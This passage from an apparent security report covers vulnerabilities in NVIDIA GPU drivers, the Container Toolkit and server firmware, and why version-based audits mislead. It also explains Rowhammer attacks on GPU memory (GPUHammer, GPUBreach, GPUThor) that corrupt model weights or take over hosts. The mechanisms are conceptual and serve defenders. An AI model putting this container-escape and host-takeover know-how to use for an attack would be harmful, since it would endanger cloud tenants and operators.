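The Container Toolkit, which is separate from the driver, has also had critical flaws. It runs in user mode with administrator rights on the host and has its own version numbers and bulletins. To exploit the flaws described here, an attacker must get the host to start a malicious container, which many AI cloud services allow any customer to do.

NVIDIA announced CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in its Container Toolkit, in September 2024. ZeroPath's *NVIDIAScape* describes it as a race condition in which an attacker can change something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports a later flaw, CVE-2025-23266, that gives a malicious container full control of the host. Wiz, a cloud security company, found it in hooks, the small programs the toolkit runs while preparing a container. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the entry in Spain's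 national vulnerability database, classifies it as an untrusted search path, meaning that a program looks for files in a place an attacker can influence. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0, and The Hacker News (2025) describes it as a potentially severe threat to managed AI cloud services.

The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 and versions up to 25.3.0 of NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit and driver on clusters. AhnLab's *Nvidia Product Security Update Advisory* lists 1.17.8 and 25.3.1 as the fixed versions. Updating the driver doesn't update the toolkit, so an inventory needs a separate entry for each.

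| Flaw | Component | What the attacker needs | Class of flaw | Result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23300 with CVE-2025-23280 | Linux driver | An ordinary program | Null pointer and use-after-free | Access to kernel memory | 535.274.02, 570.195.03 or 580.95.05 |
| CVE-2025-23282 | Linux driver | A program in a GPU container | Double free | Control of the host | Same versions |
| CVE-2026-24190 | Windows driver | An ordinary program | Missing checks | Higher privileges, not demonstrated | 596.36 or 582.53 |
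| CVE-2024-0132 | Container Toolkit | A malicious container | Race between check and use | Container escape | September 2024 update |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Container Toolkit | A malicious container | Untrusted search path | Control of the host | 1.17.8 |

### NVIDIA's driver bulletins

According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), NVIDIA rated 63 of the 98 driver flaws from September 2026 as high severity and 35 as medium. The flaws include out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free errors, integer overflows and missing access checks. Some are in firmware that comes with the driver.

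The other 16 flaws in the bulletin are in vGPU software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines. Each virtual machine has a guest driver, and a program on the host, the Virtual GPU Manager, handles the guests' requests. A flaw in the manager can undo the protection that separate virtual machines normally provide. In CVE-2025-23284, for example, a malicious guest can cause a buffer overflow in the manager, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025). The worst of the new flaws, CVE-2026-47574, is in the manager for Linux, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives its score as 9.9.

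Less than ten weeks later, on 7 December, NVIDIA announced CVE-2026-65152. According to *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* (Schock, 2026), the Linux driver checks permissions incorrectly, so an ordinary program with access to the GPU can change memory shared with the host that it should only be able to read. Someone who works at Modal, which rents out GPU computing, found the flaw. NVIDIA gave it a CVSS score of 8.8. A local flaw can score above 8.4 only if the damage extends beyond the flawed component, so NVIDIA evidently assumed that it would.

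The table counts the CVEs in NVIDIA's display driver bulletins, which also cover vGPU software. Each row for 2025 and 2026 covers one bulletin, and the rows do not add up to a full year. For example, they omit a bulletin that NVIDIA published in July 2025.

| Bulletins | CVEs |
|---|---|
| 2021 (four bulletins) | 53 |
| 2022 (four bulletins) | 58 |
| 2023 (three bulletins) | 32 |
| 2024 (four bulletins) | 27 |
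| January 2025 | 7 |
| October 2025 | 9 |
| January 2026 | 5 |
| May 2026 | 15 |
| September 2026 | 114 |
| December 2026 | 1 |

The September bulletin alone lists more than four times as many CVEs as all the driver bulletins of 2024, and slightly more than those of 2021 and 2022 combined. A flaw enters the count when NVIDIA announces it, which may be years after a programmer introduced it, and the number found depends on how hard people look. The increase therefore doesn't show that the driver became four times as dangerous.

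The way people find these flaws may have changed. NVIDIA names outside finders for seven of the nine flaws in its October 2025 bulletin. It names none for CVE-2026-47574 or the five other September 2026 flaws listed in ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). That article covers a break-in at a South Korean cloud provider, which has not disclosed which driver flaws the attackers used. A large internal review at NVIDIA would explain the missing credits, though six flaws are a small sample and the list of credits may be out of date. Automated tools may also have helped. NVIDIA credits an automated discovery engine at Tencent, alongside several people, with finding a flaw from 2025.

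CVE counts also depend on how a supplier groups its fixes. If LevelBlue's matching is right, a single CVE covers at least 16 separate fixes in the Windows driver. Another supplier might have published 16 CVEs for the same fixes, or one for the 14 identical mistakes and two for the rest.

The fall from 58 CVEs in 2022 to 27 in 2024 is likewise poor evidence that the driver was getting safer. The September figure shows that many flaws remained in the driver after years of regular fixes. It also means that delaying updates is riskier, because a server still running a driver from August 2026 may have dozens of flaws that attackers can now look for. Some flaws become public before any bulletin exists. *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day* (Paganini, 2026) reports one case from early September, when somebody released a demonstration attack for an NVIDIA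 memory error.

### Matching a driver to an advisory

Some scanners check the driver on the host. One of Tenable's checks, which Vulners reproduces, compares the version number the driver reports with the July 2025 bulletin. Such checks identify the driver, but comparing the versions can still cause problems.

NVIDIA maintains several branches of its driver at once, so a higher version number does not always mean a safer driver. For CVE-2026-24194, ZeroPath lists the fixed Linux guest drivers as 535.309.01, 580.159.03 and 595.71.05. A driver numbered 595.60 would lack the fix even though 580.159.03 has it. The version needed can also depend on the card. For CVE-2026-65152, most products in the newest branch need 620.73.04, but Tesla data-centre cards need only 620.70.10. A scanner that required 620.73.04 for every card would wrongly flag some Tesla machines.

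The official records are hard for software to read. NVIDIA's entry for CVE-2025-23280, reproduced alongside *Nvidia GPU Display Treiber* (2025) from the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, lists the affected products as families of cards such as "GeForce" and "Tesla". Its version field contains the phrase "All driver versions prior to 580.95.05", and a program that expects a number needs a special rule to read it. The BSI's entry does name the driver, but its product identifier has no version, so a scanner that relied on the identifier alone could not tell a repaired driver from a vulnerable one. GCVE marks its product identifiers for CVE-2025-23282 as "guessed" and gives NVIDIA's recent records an average grade of C.

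Computer manufacturers and Linux distributions add their own names and version numbers. Dell's *DSA-2026-169* (2026) covers CVE-2026-24190 and lists 32.0.15.9608 as the fixed driver for one laptop. Under NVIDIA's usual Windows numbering, the last five digits indicate version 596.08, which is lower than 596.21, the build LevelBlue treated as vulnerable. Dell's driver may well contain the fixes, like a Linux package with a backported fix, but a scanner that used only NVIDIA's version numbers would report it as vulnerable. SUSE Linux also distributes the driver under different package names, such as `nvidia-open-driver-G06-signed`.

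Schock points out that updating a GPU driver replaces its files on disk, but the old version stays in the kernel's memory until someone reloads the driver or restarts the machine. Administrators have a reason to put this off, because GPU servers often run jobs for weeks. In the meantime, an audit of installed packages would report the new version while the old one was still handling requests.

### Other suppliers

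AMD's and Intel's GPU drivers for Linux are part of the Linux kernel's source code, so their flaws often appear in databases under "Linux" rather than the GPU maker's name. A scanner that reads the kernel package's version can find them. Since 2024, the kernel's developers have assigned their own CVE numbers, including to a large share of ordinary bug fixes. Differences between AMD's or Intel's totals and NVIDIA's would therefore mostly reflect different policies for assigning CVE numbers. AMD also distributes its Linux driver separately for machine learning users, and this copy can differ from the one in the kernel.

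Arm's Mali and Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs are mainly in phones and other small devices, where they can run models locally. Driver updates usually have to go through the device's manufacturer. SecurityWeek reported in June 2024 that attackers were exploiting CVE-2024-4610, a flaw in the Mali kernel driver that Arm had fixed two years earlier. SecurityWeek also covered LeftoverLocals, an attack that recovers AI data from vulnerable AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs.

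Much less research seems to have been published on the drivers for Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips than on GPU drivers. Researchers can buy an NVIDIA card and test it at home, but Google and Amazon offer their accelerators mostly as cloud services, and Huawei's are hard to get in many countries. A short list of CVEs for one of these drivers would therefore be weak evidence that it is safe. Customers have to update the driver themselves if it runs in their virtual machine, but if the cloud provider runs it, they have no version number to check and must rely on the provider.

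### Open and closed driver code

NVIDIA began publishing the source code of its Linux kernel modules in 2022, and since 2024 it has recommended the open modules for both consumer and server GPUs. Quarkslab used files from the public repository to work out how to send requests directly. It could also read the fix and see that NVIDIA had applied the safer method in only one function. LevelBlue studied the closed Windows driver, so it had to reconstruct the code from machine instructions. It could see that 14 functions had gained the same check, but it had to infer what they did because their names were missing.

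Published code helps attackers for the same reasons. According to Schock, researchers disclosed two more flaws in the open modules, NvRoot and ForgePtr, in November 2026. Open code is easier to search, so those disclosures are not evidence that it has more flaws. LevelBlue's work suggests that keeping the code closed mainly slows down a skilled analyst, which would not stop a patient attacker. Being able to check whether a fix is complete seems more useful to defenders than that delay.

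`libcuda.so` and the GSP firmware remain closed. An outside researcher can follow a request through the kernel module only until the module passes it to the GPU's own processor.

Open code also lets other people build and distribute the driver. SUSE, for example, distributes signed packages that a scanner can check against SUSE's own advisories. An NVIDIA card can also run on a driver that NVIDIA did not write. Ferreira (2026), in *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*, describes an unofficial one written in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that C allows. The driver increased memory bandwidth on an older data-centre card by 26% and turned on features such as vGPU. Rust should prevent some of the mistakes described above, although code that controls hardware has to bypass some of the compiler's checks. NVIDIA's bulletins and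 version numbers do not cover this driver, so an audit that assumed every NVIDIA card used NVIDIA's driver would look up the wrong component.

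## Audits of accelerator and server firmware

Updating an NVIDIA driver also updates the firmware for the GSP, the GPU's management processor, but not the rest of the server's firmware. In NVIDIA's sample output for one DGX B200, a server with eight GPUs, the firmware update tool lists 60 items, each with its own version number.

### The firmware in one GPU server

A GPU's boot firmware, or vBIOS, starts the card before the driver loads. UEFI, the successor to the BIOS, starts the server's main processors and loads the operating system. Network cards have their own firmware, as does the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), which works even when the server is switched off.

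| Firmware | Where to read its version | How to update it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU boot firmware (vBIOS) | `nvidia-smi` or the BMC's inventory | Firmware package for the GPUs, often from the server maker |
| GSP firmware | `nvidia-smi` | Driver package |
| Network card | BMC's inventory or the card maker's tool | Card maker's tool or a server firmware package |
| UEFI | Operating system or the BMC's inventory | Firmware package for the motherboard |
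| BMC | BMC's own interface | Firmware package for the motherboard |

Only the GSP firmware can be tracked through the driver, because NVIDIA gives both the same version number (575.64 in its documentation's example). The other four need their own entries. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, released in July 2026, lists the BMC at version 26.06.24, the UEFI at 1.8.0 and the H100's vBIOS at 96.00.DA.00.0C. It also lists versions for power supplies, disks and the switches that connect the GPUs.

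The BMC usually has the most complete record. Administrators can read it through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers, which Lenovo recommends for checking its GB300 machines. But Dell's *PowerEdge* explains that, by design, the BMC's inventory screen omits the GPU baseboard while the server is off, so an audit that relied on that screen could miss all of the server's GPU firmware.

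NVIDIA's update tool compares each installed version with the firmware package the administrator has supplied and shows the result in a column headed "Up-To-Date". In NVIDIA's samples, components missing from the package get a "No", while a UEFI version newer than the one in the package gets a "Yes". These results do not depend on whether the installed version has a known flaw, although the column heading makes them easy to mistake for audit results.

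Like a new driver, new firmware may not take effect until a restart. According to NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates*, a BMC update requires restarting only the BMC, while new UEFI and GPU firmware require power-cycling the server. For some security and logic chips, an administrator has to cut the mains power.

Even with an accurate inventory, matching a version to an advisory can be difficult. CVE-2024-0141 is a flaw in the vBIOS of eight-GPU Hopper systems that lets a tenant with GPU access cause a denial of service. GCVE (2025) lists the affected versions in the form "HGX-22.10-1-rc67 (1.5.0)", which is not a vBIOS version number. NVIDIA's July 2026 release uses the same format for the HGX Management Controller, a second management controller beside the GPUs, and numbers the GPU firmware package 1.9.0. An auditor who had recorded only the vBIOS version would need a table from NVIDIA to match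 it to the versions GCVE lists.

### How signed firmware and secure boot work

Manufacturers sign firmware so that devices can reject altered copies. The manufacturer computes a hash of the firmware, then uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The device has the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

Suppose a manufacturer signs firmware with RSA, a common signature method. The public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7 and the firmware's hash is 4. The manufacturer computes 4^7 = 16,384 and divides it by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. That remainder is the signature. The device computes 16^3 = 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves 4, the same as the hash. If someone had changed the firmware, the device would compute a different hash and the comparison would fail. Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, so that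 nobody can work out the private key from the public one.

A device can check the signature when someone installs an update, and again every time it starts. Secure boot does the startup check in stages. Code that nobody can change, or a separate security chip, checks the first piece of firmware before it runs. That firmware checks the bootloader, which in turn checks the operating system's kernel. If a check fails, the device should stop booting. If one stage doesn't check the next, that next stage and everything after it are unprotected.

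On a server, UEFI Secure Boot extends the chain to the operating system. The hardware maker uses its platform key to authorise "key exchange keys", whose owners can change the lists of permitted and forbidden boot software. For example, NVIDIA's July 2026 release for the DGX H100 added a newer Microsoft key exchange key that NVIDIA had signed with its platform key.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved the firmware and that nobody has changed it since, but the firmware may still have known flaws. Manufacturers sign each release before anyone has discovered most of its flaws, and the signature remains valid after they publish a fix.

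### Putting an old version back

In a rollback attack, an attacker who can install firmware reinstalls an older release that has a known flaw and then exploits that flaw. This can work if the device accepts older releases. The attacker does not need to forge a signature because the old release still has its original one.

A common defence is a security counter. The manufacturer gives each release a number and raises it after fixing a serious flaw. The device stores a minimum number in memory that only allows increases, and refuses any release with a lower number.

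*UEFI virtual machine firmware hardening through snapshots and attack surface reduction* (2021) points out that UEFI Secure Boot forbids software by individual file or by certificate. If a bootloader has had 30 vulnerable releases, blocking them means either forbidding all 30 files or revoking the certificate, which also blocks the repaired release. A version counter could block all 30 with one change. Linux developers have since added generation numbers, which work like counters, to their bootloaders, but these don't cover the server's own firmware.

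Administrators may want to roll back firmware, for example to recover from a faulty update. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* includes a procedure for forcing a downgrade. Some components may reject some old versions, but because downgrades are possible, last month's inventory can't establish what is installed today. A compromised BMC could also report a false version number. Attestation, a signed report from the hardware, is one way to get more trustworthy version information.

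### Supermicro's repeated fixes

The check can also be faulty. In January 2025 Supermicro fixed CVE-2024-10237, a flaw that NVIDIA's security researchers had found in how its BMCs checked firmware updates. The firmware security company Binarly then examined the repaired code. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) describes the check in three steps. The BMC takes the public key from its current firmware and the signature from the new file. It then uses a table in the new file to find the signed regions and hashes them. Finally, it checks the signature against that hash.

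The weakness was that the table was part of the uploaded file, so an attacker could make the check cover genuine Supermicro code while the BMC installed something else. The attacker would need administrator access to the BMC, though Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* suggests they could instead trick an administrator into installing the file. A successful attack would give them lasting control of the BMC and, through it, the server's operating system.

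Binarly tested its findings by building modified firmware and running it. Binarly bypassed Supermicro's first fix and found a similar flaw, CVE-2025-6198, in a different version of the check on other motherboards. Supermicro repaired both, and *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reports that Binarly bypassed both repairs. The table shows this sequence for one motherboard, the X12STW-F.

| BMC firmware version | Flaw it fixed | Flaw it still had |
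|---|---|---|
| 01.06.17 | CVE-2024-10237 | CVE-2025-7937 |
| 01.07.09 | CVE-2025-7937 | CVE-2025-12006 |
| 01.08.08 | CVE-2025-12006 | None that Binarly found |

The advisory for the remaining flaw in version 01.06.17 did not appear until September 2025, so an audit that spring would have found nothing wrong with that version. Binarly sells software that detects these flaws, which gives it an interest in publicising them, but Supermicro confirmed the bypasses and issued CVEs for them. The final fixes came in January 2026, after more than a year and three rounds of releases.

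The other motherboard, the X13SEM-F, has a hardware root of trust, but this checked only the bootloader when the BMC started, so Binarly's modified kernel still ran. The board also allowed a firmware rollback from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33.

The 2026 fixes block such rollbacks on both boards, but only because the old files have a layout that the new check rejects. Supermicro did not change its signing key, so the old signatures are still valid. On the X13SEM-F, the new check runs in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the protected environment that ran the old check. An attacker with full control of that operating system could bypass the new check.

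### NVIDIA's DGX Spark

On 25 August 2026 NVIDIA announced several firmware flaws in DGX Spark, its desktop computer for AI work, and credited Alex Matrosov, Binarly's founder, with finding four of them. Three of the four have a CVSS score of 8.2, according to *NVIDIA Security Updates Fix UFM and DGX Spark Flaws* (Son, 2026). Two of these are out-of-bounds writes and the third is a null-pointer error. NVIDIA says all three could let an attacker run code. The fourth, CVE-2026-24225, is an out-of-bounds read with a score of 6.0. *Out-of-Bounds Read in NVIDIA DGX Spark MM Firmware Disclosure* (stack.watch, 2026) places it in the "standalone MM" firmware, which runs in a protected part of the processor that the operating system can't inspect.

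An attacker must already have high privileges on the machine to exploit any of the four flaws. The 8.2 scores are based on the assumption that the damage spreads beyond the flawed component, and would be 6.7 without it. The practical concern is that an attacker who gets into the firmware may remain there after the owner reinstalls the operating system.

The public descriptions do not identify the faulty functions or explain how Matrosov found the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how hard they would be to exploit. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24262* (2026) listed no attacks using that out-of-bounds write as of 24 November and gives a 0.1% chance of exploitation within 30 days.

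Owners can check for the fixes by comparing version numbers, but NVIDIA has used two naming schemes for DGX Spark versions. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists versions before 1.110.13 as affected. For CVE-2025-33189, an earlier firmware flaw found by NVIDIA's researchers, GCVE (2025) lists "All versions prior to OTA0". A scanner can't compare "OTA0" with "1.110.13" without a mapping between them.

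### One supplier behind many server brands

Many server makers build their BMC firmware by adapting MegaRAC, a product of the American company AMI, to their hardware. *SoK* (2023), a survey of UEFI security, describes a similar arrangement in which several companies have overlapping responsibilities for developing and maintaining UEFI firmware.

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that lets an attacker bypass MegaRAC's login. The BMC can accept some requests from the server it manages without a password, and an attacker can forge the information it uses to identify those requests. The attacker must be able to reach the BMC's Redfish interface, either over a network or from the server itself. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0 if that interface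 is open to the internet and 9.6 if it is accessible only from a nearby network. A search found about 1,000 BMCs exposed online that might be vulnerable.

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on a physical HPE Cray XD670, an eight-GPU server. It tested an Asus server's firmware in an emulator and only read the code for an ASRock Rack device. On the newest HPE firmware at the time, the researchers could create an administrator account. With such an account, an attacker could install malware, replace the firmware or keep the server restarting indefinitely. The attacker might also reach the GPUs' management controller. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) describes a separate flaw in NVIDIA's Hopper systems that gives a BMC administrator the same level of access to that controller.

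The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added CVE-2024-54085 to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025 and gave federal agencies until 16 July to address it. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, it was the first baseboard management controller (BMC) flaw on the list. Eclypsium had shown in 2019 that malicious BMC firmware could remain on a rented cloud server after one customer left and affect the next.

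An owner who looked up the server's name in NVD could miss this flaw. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085* lists AMI's MegaRAC SP-X, in versions 12 to 12.7 and 13 to 13.5 (excluding 12.7 and 13.5), and a group of NetApp devices, but not the HPE or Asus servers that Eclypsium tested. HPE also uses its own version numbers, such as 1.17, so an owner can't tell from them which MegaRAC version the server runs. HPE did publish an advisory for the XD670, so an auditor who also checked HPE's notices could find the flaw. An auditor who used only NVD's product names would need to know that the server contained MegaRAC.

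### How long firmware fixes take

A fix from AMI reaches a server's owner only after the server maker has added it to its own firmware. AMI released its patches for CVE-2024-54085 on 11 March 2025. Network World's *As clock ticks, vendors slowly patch critical flaw in AMI MegaRAC BMC* (2025), published on 24 April, reported that server makers were still releasing their fixes slowly.

| Server maker | Fix available | Delay after AMI's patches |
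|---|---|---|
| HPE | By the end of March 2025 | Up to 20 days |
| Asus, four motherboards | Between 12 March and 24 April 2025 | 1 to 44 days |
| Lenovo | Apparently 17 April 2025 | 37 days |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about the dates. Network World, quoted by itwbennett in *Vendors Slowly Patch Critical MegaRAC Flaw*, reported that Asus's updates were dated 12 to 28 March but appeared only in the week of the article. The same passage gives the Lenovo date, but The Hacker News (2025) had reported in March that HPE and Lenovo had already released updates. Lenovo may have published an advisory or fixed some products first. Three server makers are too few to estimate a typical delay, and those for which journalists could not find dates may have been slower.

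Delays can be far longer if nobody identifies a bug as a security problem. In August 2018 the developers of lighttpd, a small web server that MegaRAC includes, fixed an out-of-bounds read without requesting a CVE. According to Vumetric's *Intel and Lenovo servers impacted by 6-year-old BMC flaw* (2024), AMI's developers missed the fix as a result. Binarly's *How an Old Bug in Lighttpd Gained New Life in AMI BMC* (2024) reported that Intel and Lenovo products still contained the old code more than five and a half years later. Intel's affected firmware used lighttpd 1.4.45, and the fix was in 1.4.51. Intel told CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, that it would not repair its affected product because support had ended. An audit could therefore only recommend that owners of that product restrict access to the BMC or replace the server.

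When a fix exists, the owner has to take the machine out of use to install it. Updating a DGX H100 from the March 2026 firmware to the July release takes about 69 minutes for the motherboard components, if they update in parallel, and another 11 for the GPU components. Eclypsium warns that new equipment almost always comes with old firmware, so a new server is likely to need updating too.

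## Laboratory attacks on GPU memory

A GPU with fully updated software and firmware can still be attacked through its memory chips. Since 2025, researchers have used an effect called Rowhammer to change data in GPU memory that their programs had no permission to access, and several of them then took over the host computer. All of these attacks were laboratory demonstrations, mostly on one workstation card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000.

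### How Rowhammer works

DRAM, the main memory of computers and graphics cards, holds each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell regularly. GDDR6, the type of memory on the A6000, does this at least every 32 milliseconds. The cells form rows, and the rows form sections called banks.

The chip has to open a whole row to read a single value in it. Opening a row makes cells in the rows beside it lose charge a little faster. If a program opens the same row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip. Page tables can't prevent this because the program never accesses the row it changes.

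The effect has become easier to cause as manufacturers have packed cells closer together. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites earlier tests in which the first flips took about 139,000 row openings in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, which is common in phones. Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip looks for rows that programs open unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But the chip can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around this defence.

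### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that help detect and repair bit flips. Suppose a memory stores every bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one bit flips and 0000 turns into 0001, the memory can repair it, because 0001 is closer to 0000 than to 1111. Two flips produce 0011, which is equally close to both, so the memory can report an error but can't correct it. Three flips produce 0111, which is closer to 1111, so the memory wrongly changes it to 1111 and reports no error.

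Practical codes behave in much the same way but need far less space. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's workstation GPUs appear to store one byte of check data for every 16 bytes. That is 6.25% of the memory, or 3 GB of the A6000's 48 GB. ECC can also slow these cards by up to 10%.

Because of these drawbacks, many owners leave ECC off. While working on GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default. Many consumer cards don't support ECC.

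### GPUHammer

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU, meaning one with its own memory. Lin and colleagues tested four of the roughly 384 memory banks on an NVIDIA A6000 and found eight bit flips, with at least one in each bank tested. They found none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

Eight bit flips are enough to ruin a neural network if one of them hits the right bit of a weight. Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Ignoring the sign, such a number usually equals 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024), where E is a five-bit exponent and F is a ten-bit fraction. A weight of 0.125 has an exponent of 12. Flipping the exponent's highest bit raises the exponent to 28 and the weight to 8,192, which can overwhelm everything else the network computes.

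The team did this to five image-recognition models, and a single bit flip reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points. In the later GPUBreach tests, the same models started with 57% to 80% accuracy, so the flip left them with almost none.

The attack worked only if ECC was off, the attacker could run CUDA programs on a GPU that the victim was also using, and the victim's weights ended up in a vulnerable part of the GPU's memory. The attacker could damage the victim's data but couldn't read it.

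### GPUBreach

GPUBreach, from the same group at the University of Toronto, uses bit flips to give an ordinary CUDA program access to all the GPU's memory. It again requires an A6000 with ECC off. NVIDIA GPUs keep their page tables in the same memory as users' data, so Rowhammer can change the tables too. If a flip makes one of the attacker's entries point to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that table and reach any address on the GPU.

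With this access, Lin and colleagues read the memory of other programs on the card. They recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges that used cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. They also copied weights from a running language model.

The team then changed the cuBLAS library. Its GPU code is in GPU memory while a model is running, and the attacker could edit it there. They tried 1,000 random changes to branches, the instructions that decide which code runs next, and none damaged every model. A more systematic search took less than two hours and found one branch, out of 5,436, where a change did damage every model.

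Disabling that branch cut the accuracy of all five image models from up to 80% to between 0.10% and 0.12%, which the paper's summary rounds to 0%. The models were choosing among 1,000 categories, so they did about as well as random guessing. They didn't crash, and their running times changed by less than 7%, so a user would notice only the wrong answers.

### From the GPU to the host

A GPU can read and write parts of the host's main memory directly, so the CPU doesn't have to copy all the data. The IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) is hardware that limits this access to the parts the operating system has allowed. If the IOMMU is off, an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can point them at any address in the host's memory.

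GPUBreach took control of the host with the IOMMU on. The driver and the GPU exchange messages through shared areas of main memory, which the IOMMU has to leave open. Because only the GPU's own trusted components, such as the GSP, are supposed to write there, the driver used sizes and positions from these messages without checking them properly. An attacker who controls the GPU's memory access can alter the messages so that the driver writes outside its own buffer in kernel memory. The attacker can use that error to become the machine's administrator. Saileshwar, one of the researchers, told The Hacker News (2026) that the attack bypasses the IOMMU "entirely without needing it disabled".

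The driver's developers assumed that it did not need to check its own hardware, which is reasonable for a GPU that works as designed. Lin and colleagues found the same assumption in dozens of places in the driver. Ordinary driver bugs usually arise when the driver fails to check a request from a program.

The attack on the driver worked on versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, the last of which includes NVIDIA's October 2025 security fixes. It also worked on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, but only with simulated bit flips, because Rowhammer produced none on either. The researchers assumed that the attacker could learn certain kernel addresses by other known methods. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*, the whole takeover takes under 20 seconds on the A6000. That figure presumably excludes the time needed to find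 usable flips beforehand.

### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Two other teams developed similar attacks at about the same time. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 NVIDIA cards from the Ampere and Ada generations. Nearly all the RTX A6000s they tested had bit flips, so the University of Toronto's card was not unusual. By disturbing each row from both sides, they averaged 129 flips per bank, 64 times as many as GPUHammer. A program without special rights could then read and write all the host's memory.

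Wan, Guo and colleagues reached a similar result in *GeForge* by corrupting the page directory, the higher-level table that points to the page tables. The Tom's Hardware article *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports 202 bit flips on an RTX A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

Like GPUBreach, both attacks needed ECC off, but they also needed the IOMMU off. The IOMMU is commonly off, and Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) relays a report that this is the default BIOS setting.

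### GPUThor and the limits of ECC

Until August 2026, turning on ECC stopped every known Rowhammer attack on NVIDIA GPUs. ECC repaired single bit flips, and earlier attacks caused so few that two rarely fell within the same 16 bytes. GPUThor overcame ECC by causing far more flips. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on the Ampere-based RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000.

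GPUThor reports up to 500 times as many bit flips as GDDRHammer, but this compares GPUThor's best card, an A5000, with GDDRHammer's A6000. The comparison also uses 94.8 flips per bank for GDDRHammer, although Hu's team reports 129. With the A6000 for both attacks and the higher figure for GDDRHammer, the increase is about 110 times, which is still enough to change what an attacker can do. In GPUThor's tests with ECC off, which covered 16 banks, four on each card, 387 groups of 16 bytes had two flips and two groups had three.

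The researchers then turned ECC on, but only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards did not offer that setting. Reports that GPUThor took over all four cards with ECC on, such as The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026), overstate what the experiment showed.

An attacker could use the resulting errors in three ways. The simplest is to crash the card. The A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and on this generation of GPU each such error stops every program on the card until somebody resets it. If recovery takes 18 minutes, as is typical for cloud machines, the server is unavailable for more than a fifth of the day. After 18 hours, the card had also marked itself as faulty enough for a warranty replacement.

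Triple bit flips can let an attacker take over the host, because ECC may change the data to another wrong value and carry on. Researchers used one such error to take control of the host even with the IOMMU on, through the same driver weakness as GPUBreach.

Double flips were also usable. ECC detects them, but the GPU keeps running for about ten milliseconds before it stops, and the attack needs less than one millisecond. This method worked only with the IOMMU off. Of 94 double-flip errors on the A6000, 26 were in positions that suited the attack. Preparation took about four days and the attack less than two minutes, on a machine with no other users.

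| Attack | Card used for the main result | Flips per bank on an A6000, ECC off | ECC during the attack | IOMMU during the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2 | Off | Not relevant | Ruined model accuracy |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 129 | Off | Off | Access to all host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 | 2.2 | Off | Off | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | Off | On | Control of the host |
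| GPUThor, triple flips | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | On | On | Control of the host |
| GPUThor, double flips | RTX A6000 | 14,311 | On | Off | Control of the host |

### Server GPUs with HBM

Most large AI models run on data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100. These use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published a Rowhammer attack on a GPU with HBM. GPUHammer found no bit flips on an A100, and GPUThor found none on an A30. GPUThor also found none on rented Ada-generation cards.

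This is encouraging but does not show that HBM is immune. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which specialised test equipment flipped bits in HBM2 chips by opening a row about 20,000 times. The obstacle may therefore be the speed or pattern of access that a GPU program can achieve, and GPUThor's patterns were designed around the defences in GDDR6. The number of flips on the A6000 rose about 7,000-fold in little more than a year, which is a reason not to rely heavily on a failed attempt with today's methods.

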